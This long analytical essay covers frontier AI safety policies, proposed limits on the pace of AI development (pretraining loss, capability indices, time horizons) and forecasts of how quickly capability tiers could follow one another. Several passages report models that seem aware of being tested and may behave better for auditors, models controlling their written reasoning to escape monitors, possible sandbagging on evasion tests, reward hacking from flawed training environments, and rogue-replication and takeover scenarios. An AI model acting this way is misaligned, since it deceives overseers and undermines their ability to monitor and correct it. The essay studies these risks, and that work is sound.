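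When it released version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the earlier approach had partly worked. That approach had pushed the company to build better safeguards, including filters that block dangerous biological and chemical material. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require them.

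But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed because the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

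Earlier that February, Anthropic had also found it increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research, and the judgment was more subjective than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the public wouldn't have to rely only on Anthropic's judgment of whether a model had met the threshold.

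Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

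It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets public safety goals, which aren't binding commitments, and reports on its progress toward them. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. In some circumstances outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions.

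The difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone is a stronger reason for this change than the ambiguity of the tests, because better testing wouldn't solve it. If no company can build the required security, a promise to pause until it is in place might mean stopping indefinitely while rivals carry on. Ambiguous tests were less of an obstacle. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it, so it knew what to do even when it was unsure. It did adopt stronger protections in such cases, though the ambiguity kept it from making a convincing argument to everyone else.

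The critic of OpenAI's red line would probably not accept this. If companies have strong commercial reasons to continue, a report that weighs many considerations gives them more room to justify doing so than a fixed line does. A fixed line may be in the wrong place, but outsiders can at least see when a company crosses or moves it.

Risk reports can contain much more than a yes-or-no ruling, including evidence that a threshold is close. Their value depends on how much of their content outsiders can see. Zinner reports that METR, after reading the unredacted August 2026 report, thought the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Zinner also notes that Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts for future models, although its ruling that it has met the research threshold depends on expectations about those models.

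Anthropic still has plans tied to that threshold. It intends to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also wants its own testing to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty program combined. It has published more demanding recommendations for the industry but won't commit to following them on its own.

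OpenAI seems to be moving in a similar direction. In September it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. Requiring a safety case for every large run avoids deciding exactly when a model becomes dangerous enough to need one. Someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, which becomes harder as models become more capable.

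Anthropic may also start to address the speed of research directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the pace of development separately from the safeguards on individual models. A limit on pace could apply even when each model is safe enough by itself, if new models arrive faster than anyone can study them.

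## Using a measured score instead of a description

A limit on the pace of AI development needs some measure of how far AI has come. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds leave much to the companies' own judgment, including how fast research would go without AI. Some researchers would prefer a number that outsiders could check.

Laws in California and New York already use a measured score, training compute, to define frontier models, whose developers have extra safety duties. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less, and often much less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier. Training compute is easy to count, but better methods get more ability out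 of the same amount, so models under a fixed limit become more capable every year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to instead measure how much a model has learned.

### What pretraining loss measures

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a model sees the start of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

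loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 4, or about 0.66. More than half of this comes from the last token, because the model gave it such a low probability. A better model that gave the last token a probability of 0.4, and the others the same probabilities as before, would have a loss of about 0.48.

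Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2, or a loss of about 0.69, means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a file can use short codes for likely tokens and longer codes for unlikely ones. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit to store, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

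### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. Understanding what a program does or why a proof is valid helps in predicting its next line. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and that perplexity could therefore serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. It would work regardless of how much of the research AI does, so nobody would have to estimate that share.

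Loss is also attractive as a limit because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary tests do. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that may itself be risky.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732.

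He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects that by then, today's main ways of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of when they are being tested or trained. If log-perplexity kept falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

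Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The 0.68–0.70 window is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and he doesn't propose it as the first limit. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't specify where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

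The forecast relies on the past relationship between loss and ability, which is loose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent steep fall is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

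Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

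Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but the measure they suggest, perplexity, has no human reference point. A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to a median engineer, a top expert or a whole company of experts, so someone would have to establish that link separately for every limit. In a comment on the essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which seems too harsh for a first proposal.

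### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect anything a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts.

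| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is strong evidence against using loss alone. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes "other measurements". He acknowledged that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.

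A cap on loss might still slow those advances if reinforcement learning needs ever better pretrained models to build on. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are unsure how much it needs them. They find it plausible that a company could already train a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently from today's pretrained models. That AI could then most likely build smarter ones without breaking the cap.

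Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its finished model weaker. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate late in pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model has seen. These changes don't require deliberate cheating, and they cost the company almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could lower its capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results, which auditors would catch more easily.

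Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the test would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also disagree about what counts as gaming when a company has ordinary reasons to change its methods.

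Opinions differ on whether other scores would be harder to game. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks most plausible alternatives would be easier to game, although deliberately worsening loss on a known dataset would be trivial. Kaplan's comparison also makes the index look safer than it is. Scores can depend heavily on the setup, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a company could lower its index by testing a good product with a poor setup. Even Kaplan's charts use the best internal setup for Claude and the public one for OpenAI's models.

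His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward riskier training. They could start with smaller, cheaper pretrained models and add very intensive reinforcement learning, perhaps even moving some next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can strengthen misaligned behavior and teach the model to pursue high scores. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

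In support, Kaplan published scores from automated alignment audits of four models that entered the later stages of training together. The audits found less misaligned behavior in the larger pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for the auditors. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim directly. To do that, Anthropic would have to train a small model with extra reinforcement learning until it matched a large one, and then audit both.

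Pachocki's main concern is that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But Kaplan replies that pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. His reply depends on monitors improving as fast as the models they watch learn to reason silently, which his figures don't establish.

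He would keep loss as an early warning and track other things alongside it:

- the overall ability of finished models, using an index
- how well a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', so they could test unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea of waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, which would leave time for the tests.

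Both proposals apply only to the abilities of finished or nearly finished models, so companies could keep discovering better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak to rivals or let a company catch up very quickly once it abandoned the limit. They would prefer a standard that also restricted such research, but they support a perplexity limit as long as a reasonable third party applies it, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard to amend.

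### Comparing losses across companies

Anthropic's most recent losses look far lower than OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 scores 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but they are only three points apart on Anthropic's capability index, at 179.4 and 176.4. Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, so it would already have broken a limit of 0.68 applied to the published figures as they stand.

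Part of the difference comes from the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the whole text no better.

This is easy to correct by measuring loss per character instead of per token. Suppose one company's tokeniser cuts a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Another company's tokeniser cuts the same passage into 400 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.50 per token. Both models have a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character, so they compress the passage equally well. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim's objection that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

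But tokenisers alone could explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra only if Anthropic's tokeniser produced about three times as many tokens from the same text. The companies' test data probably differ too. OpenAI tests on its own code, and some kinds of text are much more predictable than others. Dividing by the number of characters can't correct for a difference in test data.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, or it would end up in training data. The mix of texts would also affect the scores. On a test made mostly of code, a company that trained heavily on code would appear closer to the limit than an equally capable one that trained more on science. Comparison might also fail if a company stopped training its models to predict one token at a time, because a model that learns by filling in many missing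 tokens at once may have no directly comparable loss.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Text contains details that no reader could predict, such as a stranger's phone number, so even a perfect model would have some loss. On OpenAI's test, a fall from 0.73 to 0.69 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.65, but only about an eighth if it were 0.40. The unknown minimum makes a fixed step in loss hard to interpret even within one company, and Pachocki lists it among the challenges for his proposal.

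A temporary freeze might not require comparing losses between companies. Each company could promise not to train a model with a lower loss than its own current best, measured on its own data. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within each family of models is the most useful information at first anyway. But such a freeze would preserve the leading company's advantage, which its rivals might not accept for long.

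### Capability indices

An index measures the finished model, so it reflects reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how this one uses item response theory, a method that also underlies many school tests. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In a common version of the method, the expected score is:

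score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability is ten points above the difficulty scores about 73%. Researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. They can then compare models that have taken different tests, and add harder benchmarks as older ones become too easy.

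A single overall score hides differences that matter for particular risks. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's public index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone worried about AI taking over a company's coding would care more about the second comparison. An AI could also get much better at hacking while its overall score barely changed.

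The score also depends on which tests go into the index. Anthropic's version, which includes its own internal benchmarks, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6, more than ten points above Epoch AI's. A legal or voluntary limit would therefore have to specify the version, the benchmarks and the setup, and someone would have to keep updating the benchmarks without shifting the scale. The formula also does not establish that a rise from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as a rise from 170 to 180, or that either rise brings a new danger.

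### Time horizon as a limit

Time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. METR's initial guess at a warning level was a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, while the critic of OpenAI's red line would halt development at two months. A month has about 170 working hours, so two months is about 340 hours, more than eight times METR's level.

Evaluators should start looking closely at what a model can do when it reaches a warning level, while the two-month level is meant to stop development. But no particular time horizon marks the arrival of a new danger. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, disagreed by a factor of 125 about the time horizon an automated coder would need.

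How reliable an AI would have to be also depends on the danger, which a 50% time horizon doesn't account for. In assessing OpenAI's models, METR has considered both rogue replication, in which an AI escapes its developer and keeps copies of itself running elsewhere, and large speed-ups of AI research. If an escape required ten steps in a row, and the AI had a 50% chance of completing each, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An AI speeding up research under human supervision can fail half the time and still be very useful, because people can discard the failures. If an AI can retry a cyberattack unnoticed, even a 1% success rate may be enough.

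The more immediate problem is that time horizons are becoming hard to measure. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Redwood Research considers the older benchmark mostly saturated at the 50% level. Even the earlier twelve-hour estimate for a Claude model was too uncertain to rule out METR's 40-hour warning level.

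Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to make. If METR wanted thirty tasks that each take an expert two months, timing one person on each would require five years of expert work. METR could estimate the times instead, but the results would be somewhat less accurate. Unless someone builds such tests well in advance, a company could pass the two-month limit before anyone could tell.

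### Which number to use

The table judges the four measures by the properties of a good tier definition.

| Measure | Would informed people agree on the score? | Is it available before the danger? | Does crossing a fixed level change the risk? | Does it depend on outside circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly | Yes, even before training | Less and less, as methods improve | No |
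| Pretraining loss | Within a company; elsewhere only with a shared test | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Perhaps, but nobody knows at which level | No |
| Capability index | With agreed benchmarks and setup | After training, often before release | Only loosely | Somewhat, through the choice of benchmarks |
| Time horizon | For short tasks | Not at the proposed levels, without new tasks | More directly for long independent work than for other risks | Somewhat, through the choice of tasks and people |

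Loss is available early and the other tests of ability take longer, so a company could use a sharp fall in loss as a signal to test a model more thoroughly. Karnofsky's easy-to-run tests have a similar role, but they are also supposed to show when a model is safe enough to skip the harder ones. A steady loss can't show that, since the capability index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss.

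Kaplan's tests of whether a model can evade monitoring probably best match the purpose of a limit. If a model can do dangerous work without the monitors noticing, its developers can no longer rely on monitoring as a safeguard, whatever the model's loss or index score. But a model could recognise the tests and deliberately do badly, so the results would be hard to trust for the most capable models. Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research would have the same difficulties as estimating labour acceleration and overall progress.

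Even a perfectly measured limit requires a judgment about when to lift it. Under Pachocki's proposal, development could continue once researchers had a successor to today's monitors, and someone would have to decide whether the new method was good enough. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use or make them wait before deploying new models, since either would slow development without requiring anyone to certify that a particular model is safe.

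## How much time would separate one tier from the next

If AI could pass from one tier to the next in a few months, researchers would barely have started studying a 10x AI before something much stronger replaced it, so distinguishing the two tiers would be of little practical help. Making companies wait between models would matter most in that case. If the tiers come years apart, companies can test safeguards on each one, governments have time to respond, and people can check whether earlier predictions about that tier were right.

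Current trends give a rough estimate for the lower tiers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the extra speed AI gives a company's programmers doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the extra speed doubled every five months. A 3x AI adds two units of work to every one that staff did before, and a 10x AI adds nine. If labour acceleration as a whole follows the same pattern as programmers' speed, going from 3x to 10x would take about 2.2 doublings, or eleven months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would shorten this to under eight months. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the staff overestimate their own speed-up, but this would distort the trend only if the bias had been growing.

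Few people expect the trend to stay steady, though. It could steepen as AI does more of the research, or flatten as other constraints slow progress.

### How progress could feed on itself

An AI that speeds up research helps build a better AI, which speeds up research further. But researchers also use up the easy ideas, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Whether the tiers arrive close together depends on which effect is stronger.

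Suppose AI has taken over the research, and each doubling of its ability lets it work twice as fast. Let d be the factor by which the work needed for a doubling grows each time. The next doubling then takes b times as long as the previous one, where

b = d / 2

Progress accelerates if b is less than 1, meaning that each doubling of the AI's ability takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last (d = 1.4) and the first takes six months, the next four take about 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4 months. The AI becomes 32 times as able in under 17 months. In theory, an endless series of doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, though the AI would run into some limit first. If d is 2.4, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and the same five doublings take almost 45 months.

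Forecasters often write this condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done doubles. The two versions are equivalent because d = 2^(1/r). Both leave out growth in the number of chips, which would shorten every step.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that this feedback is already strong at Anthropic. She starts from METR's finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Better methods are only one source of improvement, so she estimates that AI must have made methods advance two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter about equally, labour has to be four to nine times as fast to produce that gain in methods.

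Diminishing returns push Cotra's estimate higher. A company that speeds up uses up its easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate. She guesses that after several months the boost may have reached about 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report informally. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5x. If both are right, Anthropic went from just below 3x AI to 10x AI in about five months, less than half the time that Kokotajlo's steady trend implies. But Kwa counted lines of code while Cotra worked backwards from the company's overall progress, so some of the jump may come from the difference in method.

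### The AI Futures forecasts

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 16 to 18 months.

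In the newer AI Futures model, the time between tiers depends mostly on research taste. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, but an AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated what would happen if only taste kept improving after AI had taken over the research. Progress slowed down in the median case (b = 1.2), but it sped up (b below 1) in 38% of the simulations, and b was below 0.7 in 17%.

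In the full model, companies also keep adding chips, so the transition can be fairly quick even when b is above 1. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model leaves out. The three-year figure rose more because AI might also speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, and those effects would take longer to appear.

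Much of the disagreement within the group is about how quickly AI's research taste improves. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate of this rate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that putting his estimate into Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Nobody has measured this rate directly. The project estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other tasks, which may or may not resemble choosing good experiments.

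Since August, the model has also included a delay, because a better method doesn't help until a company has trained an AI system with it. This makes very fast transitions between tiers less likely, so April's figures of 1 and 1.75 years may both be somewhat too short for the current version.

The group's forecasts then moved sharply the other way. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder, so all three tiers might arrive within little more than a year if companies don't deliberately slow down.

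METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept the existing model but used only the simulations that matched this estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Few simulations matched it, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group looked into why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A model that missed the current pace by so much is a weak guide to how far apart the next few tiers will be, even after this correction.

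Complexity may be part of the problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It criticises the larger model for depending too much on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, because changing that assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Under deliberately conservative assumptions, METR's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. That transition would take a few years and would not require AI to reach superhuman research taste. But the note came out in February, nine months before METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

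Others now think even the highest tiers could come very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a well-known essay arguing for a slow takeoff, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is the simplest reason to expect a slower passage. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

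overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI made 90% of the work in a 100-day research project 30 times as fast, those 90 days would shrink to 3, but the other 10 would remain. The project would take 13 days, an overall speed-up of about 7.7 times. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than three more days. Even an AI that did its share instantly could not make the project more than 10 times as fast.

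Amdahl's law assumes that people can't get around the slow part by working differently. A reader of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code worked through the strictest case, in which every line of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding can at most double the code they produce. Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much. So either much of the extra code adds little, or researchers can replace some of their slow thinking with quick trials. Both are probably partly true, which would make the law too pessimistic for research but still relevant.

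Newman had raised the law as an objection to *AI 2027*. Greenblatt replied that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. An AI that speeds up 90% of the research by a factor of 30 but can't do the rest is not a superhuman AI researcher. By the time an AI qualifies, there is no slow 10% left for people to do, so the law can't limit what happens next.

This reply works for human labour, but it moves the delay to an earlier stage instead of removing it. If AI takes two more years to learn the last tenth of the work, the superhuman AI researcher arrives two years later, and the gap between it and the automated coder grows by the same amount. That would give people more time to study automated coders. The reply also covers only skills and not computing power, since an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them when the researcher is an AI.

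### Waiting for chips

A company with much faster researchers could give them a larger share of its chips, but it has little computing power to shift from other uses. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for experiments and a quarter each for serving customers and for large training runs. He thought an automated company might use three-fifths for experiments, a fifth for running its AI workers and a fifth for training. Experiments would then get only 1.2 times as much computing power, which by his 2026 formula would make research about 9% faster. Any larger gain has to come from buying more chips or using them better.

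Forecasts depend heavily on how strong this bottleneck is. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to its model in 2025, this change alone pushed back the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year. But the project's figures, like Greenblatt's exponents, are based partly on judgment. The best evidence would come from giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power, which companies have little reason to do on purpose.

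Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger, at first largely agreed with METR's findings about Anthropic but came to think that chips explain much more of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. He considers faster growth in experiment compute extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

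By Greenblatt's formula, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would then take labour acceleration of only about 3x, compared with 5.3x if compute had stayed on trend. An observed doubling could therefore mean that Anthropic has a 3x AI or one well on the way to 10x. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, while METR's tentative figure was about 80%. If he is right, each further step will need many more chips, and rules that limit computing power for research would lengthen the time between tiers.

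Tadepalli also tested the high estimates of labour acceleration by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. If AI made staff 7 times as fast, the formula implies that a company should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing the AI. With a further assumption about the value of extra staff, it should even prefer losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and by his reading the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply labour acceleration of only about 1.3x.

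That figure is probably too low for comparison with the others. The 1.3x measures improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while Greenblatt's scale measures improvement since January 2023. The survey also covered a different company from the one METR studied. Still, the trade-off question has an advantage over asking people how much faster they work, because they have to compare AI with something whose value they know. The result lends some support to Tadepalli's view that 7x or 12x is too high.

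METR's investigators saw less reason to expect a slowdown. According to Lorica, they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Their finding carries weight because they had far better access than Tadepalli. But it covers only a year, and a chip shortage would get worse as labour sped up.

### From AI research to everything else

An AI that can do all AI research might still take a long time to match experts in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings don't apply to this step, because they concern only how far AI has automated AI research. An AI might need data from law firms, hospitals or factories before it could do their work, and faster research inside an AI company wouldn't necessarily provide that data. The AI Futures model treats the step as one more stage of AI research and uses what the project calls a very rough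 conversion from research ability to general ability.

The gap between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that matches experts in every field depends partly on how much work the definition of a superhuman AI researcher covers. The gap is short on Greenblatt's broad reading and longer on a narrow one, so forecasters who agree on when AI will match experts in every field could still disagree about its length.

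There is a further delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability having effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it transforms society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to find out whether drug testing could safely become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

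AI could advance quickly from one tier to the next even if most institutions adopt it slowly. A company could go from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI within a year, while most hospitals were still learning to use models older than both. Whether slow adoption makes people safer depends on the risk. Mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to adopt AI. But an AI company that uses AI to build a stronger successor needs only its own staff to cooperate, and they adopt new models sooner than almost anyone. Someone who steals the model doesn't have to wait for society to adapt either.

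Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Most of the evidence for rapid acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI improves much more slowly at open-ended research, an automated coder could arrive years before a superhuman AI researcher.

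### Observations that would favour each side

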